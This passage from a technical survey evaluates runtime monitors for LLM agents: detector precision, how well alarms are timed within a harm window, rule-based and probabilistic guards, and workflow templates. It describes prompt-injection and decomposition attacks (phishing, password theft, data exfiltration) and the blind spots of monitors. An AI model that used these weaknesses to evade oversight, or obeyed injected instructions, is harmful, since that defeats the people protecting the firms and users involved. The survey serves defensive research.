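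A somewhat higher AUROC can greatly increase precision. Abbasi and colleagues' sequence detector had an AUROC of 0.936 and flagged only 4.5% of good runs, so its precision at 2% prevalence was 0.238, three times that of the combined detector. However, it caught only 68% of attacks, and these figures are for familiar tools. The word-frequency detector flagged none of the 825 good test runs, which implies a precision of at least 0.77, but it had learned the wording of AgentDrift's traces.

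### Which good runs does the monitor have to ignore?

Precision also depends on what the good runs look like. The combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary good runs but 38.7% of hard negatives, the harmless runs in AgentDrift that look suspicious. Abbasi and colleagues calculated its precision at 2% prevalence for three mixtures:

| Good runs | Precision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 0.117 |
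| 73% ordinary, 27% hard negatives | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.039 |

The detector, its threshold and the attack rate are the same in every row. With the middle mixture, the attack rate would have to rise to about 3.2% to match the precision in the first row, or fall to about 1% to match the last. A firm whose agents often send reports to outside auditors could therefore get far more false alarms than one whose agents mostly answer routine questions, even if both face the same number of attacks.

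Monitors also flag runs in which the agent resists an attack. The combined detector flagged 21.8% of these runs on AgentDrift. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck flagged 21.2% of unsuccessful attacks with Llama 3.3 70B and 6.3% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Someone deciding whether to reverse a payment would count these flags as false alarms.

Abbasi and colleagues also calculated AlignmentCheck's precision at 2% prevalence, using its released rule, which flags a run if any step looks misaligned:

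| | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.096 | 0.320 |
| AgentDrift | 0.073 | 0.054 |

The result of 0.320 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.203 to 0.591, because it depends on about 15 flagged runs out of 392 good ones. Before querying the models, Abbasi and colleagues predicted that the upper end of the interval would stay below 0.5 on both benchmarks. The prediction held for Llama but failed for Claude on AgentDojo, so they can't rule out that most alarms there would be true. On AgentDrift, the same rule and model would produce more than 17 false alarms for every true one. AgentDrift's hard negatives may explain part of this difference.

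All these figures assume an attack rate, and nobody has established the real one. Abbasi and colleagues call it "small and unknown". They tested rates from 1% to 10%, and the lower end reflects the size of their test sets, not data from working systems. Applying the formula to their published recall and false-positive rates shows how much the assumption matters:

| Share of runs hijacked | Precision, combined detector on AgentDrift | Precision, AlignmentCheck with Claude on AgentDojo |
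|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.72 |

The precision an operator needs depends on what happens after an alarm. If an analyst takes ten minutes to review each one, the combined detector's 2,036 alarms would take about 340 hours, or 2.2 hours for each attack found. That may be worthwhile if a typical attack costs the firm £4,800 and the analyst can still recover the money. But if the software automatically blocks every flagged payment, it will stop about 12 legitimate payments for each fraudulent one, and staff will probably turn it off.

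A second monitor could check the first one's alarms, but it would also miss some attacks or failures the first had caught. Dubey simulated a lightweight monitor that refers suspicious steps to a language model judge. When the judge was assumed to catch 90% of failures and flag 2% of healthy cases, this setup achieved 82% of the detection that judging every step would, with about 8% of the calls. Dubey then tested a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts. It caught only 55% of failures and flagged 5% of healthy cases. At those rates, the setup's share of detection fell to 43%.

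### The harm window

The detectors in Abbasi and colleagues' study score finished runs, so an analyst would learn about the 154 attacks in the example only after the runs had ended. To measure whether an alarm comes in time, Pramod and colleagues mark a harm window in each harmful trace. The window opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when the agent makes the tool call that achieves the attacker's overall goal.

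In one decomposition attack, a user gets an agent to steal a company's financial data through a series of requests. The trace has 72 messages, numbered from 0, and the harm window runs from message 25 to message 68.

| Message | What the agent does | An alarm here is |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts an email that tricks staff into revealing passwords | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email | In the window |
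| 41–44 | Collects the passwords from the replies | In the window |
| 51 | Logs in to the company's portal as an employee | In the window |
| 67 | Commits to sending the financial data to the attacker | In the window |
| 68 | Sends the data | In the window |
| 71 | Reports that the work is finished | Late |

The interval metric is the share of harmful runs in which the first alarm (*t\**) falls between the message that opens the window (*E*) and the one that closes it (*X*), so that *E* ≤ *t\** ≤ *X*. Ordinary recall also counts runs where the first alarm comes before or after the window. The table compares the two measures for monitors using Gemma, with the false-positive rate capped at 10%.

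| Monitor | Decomposition: flagged | Decomposition: in the window | Injection: flagged | Injection: in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Content-judging | 96% | 17% | Limit not reachable | Limit not reachable |
| Action-judging | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The content-judging monitor has the highest recall on decomposition attacks but the worst timing. The action-judging monitor flags 94% of these attacks, but at best its first alarm falls inside the window in only 43%. The pattern also appears with models other than Gemma. Across ten monitor models, on the version of the attacks without added harmless requests, the action-judging monitor's share inside the window ranged from 43% to 56%, and on every model it was higher than that of the other main monitors tested.

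The two percentages for a monitor may come from different thresholds, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold for each measure separately. They also chose the thresholds using the test runs, which an operator could not do. When they set thresholds on separate good runs instead, the share inside the window fell by about 12 points on average for decomposition attacks and by less than one point for injection. A 12-point drop would leave the action-judging monitor at about 31% on decomposition attacks.

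Alarms are better timed on injection attacks than on decomposition attacks, even though the window is much shorter (a median of two messages, compared with ten). Before the agent reads the attack text, it has only done what the user asked, so usually nothing triggers an early alarm. The first message the action-judging monitor can react to is therefore normally the one in which the agent decides to obey, and that message opens the window.

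### Is an early alarm a mistake?

Almost all the mistimed alarms on decomposition attacks come too early, often because the monitor reacts to preparation for the attack. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early alarms and found that the trace already contained something harmful in all but one.

Some alarms narrowly miss the window. The content-judging monitor often reacts to the user's request, just before the agent's agreement opens the window. After an adjustment for this, its timing is about as good as the action-judging monitor's. When Pramod and colleagues also accepted alarms up to four messages before the window, the share of well-timed alarms rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they compared.

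Raising the threshold can also improve the timing. Suppose a monitor rates the draft of the phishing email at 6 and the decision to send it at 8. With a threshold of 5, the first alarm comes at the draft and counts as early, but raising the threshold to 7 delays it until the decision to send, when it counts as well timed. The higher threshold will also miss any attack whose highest score is 6, so an operator may have to accept lower recall to get better timing.

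Pramod and colleagues argue that very early alarms are too disruptive because they stop an agent before it has done anything wrong. This is a good reason not to end a run at the first suspicious request. The dishonest clerk might ask for a list of inactive suppliers, but most people who make that request are doing ordinary office work rather than planning a fraud.

An alarm before the window is still some evidence that the run will turn out badly, because the monitor flags no more than 10% of ordinary runs at the chosen threshold. An early alarm also leaves more time to investigate. The bookkeeper could require confirmation before any supplier's bank details change, which would protect against the clerk without stopping the agent's other work.

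This evidence would be weaker in a workplace where harmless runs resemble preparation for an attack, as when a security team asks an agent to draft a fake phishing email for staff training. The good runs in the decomposition test are ordinary tasks, so its 10% limit does not show how often the monitor would flag work like this.

Whether an alarm counts as early also depends on the labelling rules. The model that marked the start of each window was instructed to treat a draft as harmless until someone sends it. If a company forbade its agents even to draft phishing emails, an alarm at message 14 would be correct. The model labelled no action as concretely harmful in 105 of the 1,164 decomposition attacks, and Pramod and colleagues left these out of the timing results.

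A monitor's usefulness depends on both precision and timing. If 200 of 10,000 runs were decomposition attacks and the action-judging monitor performed as it did in the test, it would raise about 86 alarms inside the harm window and up to 980 on good runs.

### Failures that end too soon

Failures can leave a monitor too little time to build up evidence. Dubey's main monitor uses CUSUM, which adds up surprise over several steps, while the Mahalanobis detector scores each step separately. Across 1,002 runs with injected failures, the advantage of accumulating evidence grew with the number of steps left after the failure began:

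| Steps after the failure began | Difference in share of failures caught |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0.09 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.14 |
| 9 or more | 0.40 |

If a run ends soon after the failure, the accumulating monitor's sum may never reach the threshold, even if a person would clearly see the failure. On two datasets with short runs, a variant of the Mahalanobis detector ranked runs better than the accumulating monitor, with AUROCs of 0.848 against 0.777 on one and 0.665 against 0.556 on the other. Those datasets also had the fewest healthy runs for fitting, so short runs may not be the only cause.

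The length of runs can also make a monitor seem worse with one language model than with another. Dubey's monitor caught 38% of failures by a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent and 57% of failures by a Qwen agent on the same kind of task. The Gemini runs typically ended four steps after the failure began, compared with eight for Qwen. Among failures that left the monitor a similar amount of time, it caught 53% for Gemini and 56% for Qwen, so most of the difference came from how quickly the runs ended.

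In 61% of the failures on AFTraj-2K, the run ends within three steps of the failure's onset, and neither monitor detected any of these at a false-positive rate of 5%. Only 53 of the 771 failures (6.9%) leave nine or more steps after onset. Of those, the accumulating monitor caught 51% and the Mahalanobis detector 17%. The small number of steps after onset is largely why Dubey's monitor caught so few failures on this benchmark, even though it ranked the runs fairly well. A monitor that recognised failures immediately would do better, but most of these runs would still have no more than three steps left to respond.

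An early alarm helps only if there is a useful response to it. In 25 live runs with injected failures, Dubey's software tried to repair the run after each of 21 alarms. Retrying worked only for goal drift, where it fixed four runs out of five. When a tool was broken, retrying gave the same bad result. An alarm could still save time by ending the run, though the task would remain unfinished. Agents caught in a loop stopped after 10 steps instead of 30.

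### Intervening before the first hazard

Lin and colleagues measure timing differently for DreamGuard, the monitor that predicts the state an action would lead to. They mark the first hazardous step in each unsafe run, which is the earliest action that would cause concrete harm if the agent carried it out. Pre-hazard intervention recall is the share of unsafe runs in which the monitor intervenes before that step:

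number of runs with *d* < *h* / number of runs with a hazardous step,

where *d* is the step of the first intervention and *h* is the first hazardous step.

DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs early when tested on new runs from SafetyDrift, the benchmark it was trained on. Its ordinary recall was also 96.3%, so it caught no unsafe runs late. The percentage probably represents 26 of 27 runs. Several competing monitors' scores fit a total of 31 runs better, so their comparison with DreamGuard may not be exact.

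Pre-hazard intervention recall and the interval metric score alarms in nearly opposite ways. Lin and colleagues count an alarm just before the agent's first harmful act as a success, while Pramod and colleagues count it as early. DreamGuard can block an action, so an alarm at the hazardous step could also prevent the harm, but pre-hazard intervention recall doesn't count that alarm as a success.

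The measure also has no penalty for intervening far too soon, so a monitor can improve its score by raising more alarms of every kind. A score for early intervention therefore means little without the false-positive rate. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard scored only 34.8% and flagged 9.8% of safe runs. Another monitor, TRACES, scored 48.4% but flagged 36% of safe runs. A version of DreamGuard trained without the first stage, in which the model learns how runs normally develop, scored 63.0% but flagged 92% of safe runs.

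Lin and colleagues report that DreamGuard's average lead on SafetyDrift was 3.63 steps. Training labelled only the hazardous step and the three before it as risky, so some interventions must have come before the steps that would be labelled risky. DreamGuard also reads the task instruction, so it may have learned which tasks tend to end badly as well as how risk develops during a run.

Lin and colleagues report an average lead of 0.61 steps on ASSE-Security. They define this as the average over successful early interventions only, but each of those must come at least one step early, so the average can't be below 1. They probably averaged over all unsafe runs, which would mean that successful interventions came about 1.75 steps early on average. With a lead this short, small differences in labelling the first hazardous step matter. Two human reviewers chose exactly the same step in 79.6% of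 the runs and settled their disagreements before the evaluation.

The monitor's speed also matters if the agent has to wait for a verdict before each action. DreamGuard took an average of 0.025 seconds per action, while GuardAgent and SafePred, two monitors that reason with a large language model, took between 5 and 19 seconds.

Lin and colleagues also let DreamGuard intervene in live runs by an agent using GPT-5.1, with simulated tools and 100 tasks from ASSE-Security. With DreamGuard, 35 of the 48 unsafe cases ended safely, compared with 9 without a monitor. The agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks with DreamGuard and 49 without a monitor. With another monitor, TS-Guard, 32 of the unsafe cases ended safely and the agent completed as many harmless tasks as with DreamGuard, so the test is too small to show that DreamGuard is better.

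The live test used a much looser threshold, chosen to flag 60% of safe calibration runs, so it is surprising that only two harmless tasks were lost. Nearly half the test cases were unsafe. If only 2% of runs were unsafe, and DreamGuard had the same recall and false-positive rate as in its recorded AgentDojo test, only about one in 20 of its alarms would be correct (a precision of 0.05).

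## How much accuracy does generality cost?

A monitor built for one task can raise much more precise alarms than a generic monitor because it can use facts about the task, such as which tool calls it requires or which accounts the firm pays. In the most direct comparison so far, simple checks written for a set of tasks caught slightly more failures than a statistical monitor and raised no false alarms, while the statistical monitor flagged 17% of good runs. But that comparison covers only one narrow kind of task. Task-specific monitors also need upkeep whenever the task changes.

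### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers comparing two monitors should test them on the same traces at the same false-positive rate, because an easy dataset or a low threshold can make a poor monitor look good. They should also account for the local knowledge each monitor received, such as rules, lists of permitted actions, or runs from the same deployment. A monitor with 25 rules for a benchmark's 25 risks ought to beat one with no rules, so researchers should measure how much the rules improve accuracy and how much work they take.

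None of the comparisons below meets all three conditions. Dubey ran two kinds of monitor on the same runs, but the monitors had different false-positive rates. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (*TRACEAEGIS*, 2025) had the same language models judge the same traces with and without knowledge of the normal workflow, but the false-positive rates again differed. Results for the other specific monitors mostly come from their own tasks, so they provide little evidence of how a generic monitor would have done.

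### Checks written for the task

In Dubey's comparison, the agent had to collect figures with its tools and report a total. One check recomputes the total from the tool results the agent received, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. Neither check has a threshold or needs training data. The statistical monitor, by contrast, learns normal behaviour from healthy runs and adds up how unexpected the agent's behaviour is.

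| | Total check | Both checks | Statistical monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, low temperature | 60% | 96% | 54% |
| Good runs flagged, low temperature | 0 of 63 | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Failures caught, high temperature | 65% | 96% | 40% |
| Good runs flagged, high temperature | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 6 of 38 (16%) |

The advantage of the checks is probably larger than it appears, because the false-positive rates differ. To avoid almost all false alarms, the statistical monitor would need a higher threshold and would catch fewer failures.

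However, Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in the low-temperature runs, so those runs were not a fair test. Dubey then froze the checks and applied them to 120 new runs. The total check caught 54% of failures, both checks together caught 93%, and neither flagged any of the 64 good runs. Across the two sets, the checks raised no false alarms in 127 good runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%. Nobody has yet replicated these results.

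The checks also worked unchanged on agents using Llama 3.1 8B, catching all 110 failures and flagging none of the 10 good runs. These specific checks carried over to a new language model better than the general-purpose statistical monitor, which had fallen to near chance after a change of model until it was refitted.

The checks are specific to the task. The total check works only if the answer contains a total that software can recompute from the tool results. The required-calls check, which accounts for more than a third of the failures caught, needs a list of calls for each task. That list is easy to write for paying an invoice but much harder for open-ended research, where the calls an agent should make depend on what it finds.

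Even for the bookkeeper's agent, the list would have to require a successful payment call, because the failing agent called the payment tool four times without success. The injected payment would pass both checks, because the agent made every required call and the £4,800 matches the email.

A third check compares each tool result with the forms the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of runs with corrupted content and 44% of loops, but no other kind of injected failure. Nearly all its alarms came within one step of the failure's start.

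A specific alarm may also make a failure easier to repair. Dubey rolled back 55 wrong runs to an earlier step and let the agent continue. Retrying alone fixed 16% of them, while telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%. But a general instruction to re-check the work fixed 36%, so much of the gain may not depend on knowing the exact fault.

### Rules for known dangers

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules about what an agent may do, and tests it on coding agents, household robots and a self-driving system. A rule names an event, such as a payment about to happen, and one or more conditions. If all the conditions hold, the software stops the agent, asks the user, takes another action, or has the language model reconsider.

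The bookkeeper's firm could write a rule that asks for confirmation before any payment to an account outside its supplier list. The rule would hold the £4,800 payment however convincing the attacker's email was. A prompted monitor without the list could only guess whether the new account belonged to Harlow Print.

Wang and colleagues tested the coding agents on 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds and wrote a rule for each kind. The agents tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The published figure of over 90% fits these counts only if one leaves out two kinds of risk that turned out to be absent from the agents' code. Reviewers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless. The test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

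The household test did include safe tasks. Twelve rules covered 250 hazardous tasks, and one rule about pouring liquids covered 96 of them. With the rules in place, the agent carried out no hazardous tasks, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules worked very well against these known dangers, but Wang and colleagues wrote them from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the test doesn't show whether they would catch a danger that nobody had described.

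Rules written by a language model take less work but are less accurate. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1, now an old model, a tenth of the risky coding cases as examples, and the rules it wrote flagged 87% of the rest. For driving, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. The household result is unclear because the paper gives 95.56% as both the rules' precision and the share of risky cases they stopped. That share should equal the recall, which the paper gives as 70.96%.

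The generated rules were sometimes too narrow and sometimes too broad. One matched only the sensitive files that had appeared in the examples. Another, generated from a vague instruction about unsafe pouring, banned all pouring, including watering a plant. A newer model might generalise better from the examples, but someone would still have to specify which of a firm's files are sensitive.

### Predicting an unsafe state

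An AgentSpec rule responds when a dangerous action is about to happen. ProbGuard (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is meant to warn earlier by estimating how likely the run is to become unsafe.

A domain expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The expert marks the unsafe states and rules out impossible transitions between states. Software then converts recorded runs into sequences of states and counts how often each state follows another. These counts give the probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

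Suppose a household agent must not leave a lit stove for more than ten minutes, and the chain has three states:

- **Away:** the stove is on and the agent has just left the kitchen.
- **Off:** the agent has switched the stove off.
- **Unsafe:** the agent has been away for more than ten minutes with the stove on.

Of 100 recorded transitions from Away, 50 stay in Away, 40 go to Off and 10 go to Unsafe. For simplicity, treat Off and Unsafe as final. The probability *p* of eventually reaching Unsafe from Away is the chance of going there directly, plus the chance of staying in Away and facing the same risk again:

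*p* = 0.1 + 0.5*p*, so *p* = 0.2.

The probability of remaining safe is therefore 0.8. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below the threshold, so it would intervene here with a threshold of 0.9 but not with one of 0.7.

ProbGuard can add one to the count of every permitted transition to avoid treating rare events as impossible. This raises *p* only to 0.21 with 100 transitions, but to 0.29 with 10 transitions in the same proportions. Wang, Wei and colleagues used only 30 runs for each task. They calculated that bounding the error at 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 runs, and a stronger guarantee could take many more.

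In the household test, 40.6% of runs without a monitor ended unsafely and the other 59.4% completed the task. Wang, Wei and colleagues then had ProbGuard halt any run that looked too risky. If halting was the only effect of the monitor, the published results imply these rates:

| Threshold | Unsafe runs prevented | Successful runs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 87% | 66% |
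| 0.9 | 94% | 82% |

The headline 94% reduction in unsafe runs therefore came from a setting that also stopped most of the useful work. The results were much better when ProbGuard warned the agent and let it continue. At a threshold of 0.9, this prevented 65% of unsafe outcomes and lost 20% of completed tasks. Many alarms were presumably still false, but a false warning disrupts the agent's work less than halting the run does.

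The driving tests show a similar trade-off, although the driving software was not an LLM agent. With a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms in the safe scenarios and warned of violations 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. With a threshold of 0.7, it gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but flagged every safe scenario.

AgentSpec looks far better than ProbGuard on household tasks, because it eliminated the hazards and lost only about 7% of the safe tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed. Both were tested on tasks from SafeAgentBench, but the papers don't establish that the tasks were the same, and AgentSpec's designers wrote its rules for hazards they already knew about. When Wang, Wei and colleagues compared the two systems directly, they measured overhead, not detection, and found that ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens. They also present ProbGuard as a way to avoid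 writing rules by hand, but an expert must still define the unsafe states, and the code describing the household states is about 200 lines long.

### Templates of normal work

TraceAegis learns the normal behaviour of an agent in one workflow. Liu and colleagues tested it on an agent that directs patients to hospital departments and one that submits a company's purchase requests. From recorded tool calls, TraceAegis identifies which tools usually run before others and splits each run into short units, such as looking up a symptom and then fetching the orthopaedic department's checklist. A language model summarises when each unit occurs, for example after a patient reports knee or arm pain.

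In a new run, TraceAegis first flags any sequence of calls it has never seen. If the sequence is familiar, the language model checks whether the conditions fit. Sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry would fail this second check.

The test had 300 abnormal runs for each agent. Half had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and half had a familiar sequence with something wrong in its content. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which imply that there were also 300 normal runs for each agent.

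| | Recall, model alone | Recall, with templates | False positives, model alone | False positives, with templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, GPT-OSS 120B | 78% | 97% | 2% | 8% |
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS 120B | 49% | 93% | 2% | 6% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 93% | 4% | 7% |

The templates raised recall in all four cases, but they also raised false alarms in three. The clearest evidence of a real gain comes from DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic agent, where recall rose and false alarms fell.

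Local knowledge mattered most for purchase requests with a familiar sequence but the wrong content. GPT-OSS alone caught 13 of these 150 runs, and with templates it caught 130. In one case, a request for a supplier audit went to the equipment division, although this company treats audits as a service. The request looks harmless, and another company might handle it that way, so a monitor needs information about how this company works to find the mistake.

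Poorly organised knowledge can make a monitor less accurate than no knowledge at all. When Liu and colleagues removed the step that splits runs into units, the F1 score of GPT-OSS on the clinic agent fell from 0.95 to 0.50, below the 0.87 it had achieved with no templates. The language model had mixed together the conditions for several departments and left some out.

A security team at a technology company also attacked a working agent, and TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered sequences. The paper gives no false-positive rate for that test. All of these agents followed fairly fixed workflows, which suits templates. An agent that works differently on every task would leave few stable patterns to learn.

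### When tools or workflows change

The evaluations of AgentSpec, ProbGuard and TraceAegis include no tests in which the tools or workflow changed after setup, but each monitor's design suggests what would go wrong.

| Monitor | Local knowledge | Likely effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Dubey's checks | How to recompute the total, and the calls each task requires | An outdated list causes missed failures or false alarms |
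| AgentSpec | 25 rules for coding, 12 for household tasks and 6 for driving | A rule for an old tool name no longer applies |
| ProbGuard | Definitions of states and of what is unsafe, and 30 runs per task | The probabilities describe the agent's old behaviour |
| TraceAegis | Recorded normal runs of the workflow | New but proper sequences raise alarms |

Missed threats are harder to notice than false alarms. If the bank renames its payment tool and nobody updates the AgentSpec rule, the rule stops protecting the account without raising an alarm. If the firm adds an approval step, TraceAegis may flag every payment until it has learned the new workflow, which is more annoying, but someone will notice.

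Generic monitors still need some of this work. The statistical monitor needs healthy runs from each new deployment, and detectors trained on attacks can lose accuracy on unfamiliar tools. A full comparison would therefore include the upkeep of both kinds of monitor over several months of changes, but none of these papers does this.

### Combining monitors

An operator can run a lightweight generic monitor, some local checks and a language-model judge together. How well this works depends on how the operator combines their verdicts.

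Dubey's language-model judge caught about half of failures overall, including all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context. The statistical monitor caught every case of corrupted context in the same data. On other datasets it missed most malformed data and wrong documents, so the two monitors may not have the same strengths elsewhere.

If the monitor referred suspicious steps to the judge, and an alarm counted only when the judge agreed, the monitor would correctly refer every case of corrupted context, but the judge would dismiss about 82% of them. This probably helps explain why escalation to the real judge did so badly in Dubey's simulation. It did, however, need only about 6% as many judge calls as judging every step.

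If either monitor can raise an alarm alone, their strengths add up, but so do their false alarms. Ten monitors that each flag 1% of good runs would together flag

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

of good runs, provided that their mistakes are independent. A precise local check, such as the one that flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, is therefore much easier to add than another statistical monitor with a false-positive rate of 5%.

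The time each check takes is another reason to use a layered design. Dubey's monitor takes about 200 microseconds to score a step, and preparing the data typically takes another 674. AgentSpec takes one to three milliseconds to check its conditions. ProbGuard's calculation takes 430 milliseconds from scratch, but less than 50 for household tasks if the software computes the probabilities in advance.

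A language-model judge needs a model call for each step it judges. At five seconds per call, the low end for the slower monitors that Lin and colleagues timed, judging 1,000 steps would take 83 minutes, and judging only 6% of them would take five minutes. The statistical monitor would score all 1,000 in under a second. TraceAegis falls between the two because it can compare sequences without a language model but needs one to check their content.

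### Does each requirement need its own monitor?

Ferrando argues that requirements need different kinds of monitor when they depend on different information. For example, an agent that responds to computer incidents must have a recent approval and a recent backup before it applies a fix. Temporal logic expresses this rule well because the rule depends on the order of events. The agent must also send reports only to permitted addresses and without secrets, which a short program can check by inspecting each report's address and text.

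A precise condition underlies this argument. Let *o*(*τ*) be what a monitor receives from run *τ*, and let *b*(*τ*) be the correct verdict. A monitor can always be right only if, for every pair of runs *τ* and *τ*′,

*o*(*τ*) = *o*(*τ*′) implies *b*(*τ*) = *b*(*τ*′).

If two runs look identical to the monitor but need different verdicts, it must get at least one wrong, however good its method is.

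Ferrando demonstrated this with eight requests to send a report, six of them improper. With events from both LangGraph and MCP, the monitors made no mistakes. When Ferrando removed the labels that identify each incident, the monitors allowed one improper report because an approval for one incident looked like an approval for another. With only the MCP events, the monitors had no record of approvals and blocked both proper reports.

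Removing events that seem irrelevant can also change a verdict. If approval must appear within the last six recorded events, leaving out routine diagnostic steps can make an old approval look recent.

In another test, Ferrando ran the two monitors separately and together on seven constructed sequences of actions:

| Active monitors | Improper actions carried out (of 6) | Proper actions blocked (of 28) |
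|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Each monitor caught errors that the other missed. But Ferrando designed the sequences around these two requirements, so the perfect score doesn't predict accuracy on real incidents.

A single language model might be able to read the whole trace and apply both requirements. The action-judging monitor in the Oxford benchmark handled two threats with one prompt, and Ferrando did not compare the two-monitor system with a similar monitor. Such a monitor meets the information condition if the trace contains enough evidence. Reliability is a stronger objection, because a language model may misjudge whether an approval came six or seven events ago, whereas the temporal monitor matched an independent calculation in all 5,910 comparisons.

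Another approach, used in Ferrando's software, is to make the interface generic and keep the monitors specific. The software converts events into a common form and translates the monitors' different verdicts into shared terms such as "permit" or "reject". An operator can replace one monitor without changing the others. When monitors return a verdict immediately, one adds 0.28 milliseconds to a tool call, and eight together add 0.87 milliseconds.

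A generic monitor still requires work specific to each agent. To connect the temporal monitor to the incident agent, Ferrando had to choose 17 data fields and write 57 lines of code to interpret them. Someone also had to decide what counts as approval and how long it stays valid.

A monitor can therefore use the same code across tasks to record events, hold tool calls, combine verdicts and raise alarms, with an adapter for each framework. The same rule language or Markov-chain software can also work for both a kitchen and a car. A language model can supply general knowledge, for example that an agent shouldn't log in with stolen passwords. But the monitor still needs knowledge from each deployment to tell good runs from bad ones there, such as the firm's supplier accounts, the calls a task requires, or the normal number of retries.

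The accuracy a generic monitor loses depends on how much it needs to know about the specific deployment. A good one may lose very little on a phishing email. But it has almost no evidence to detect an ordinary-looking invoice with a false account number, while a rule that checks account numbers against the supplier list could stop the payment every time.
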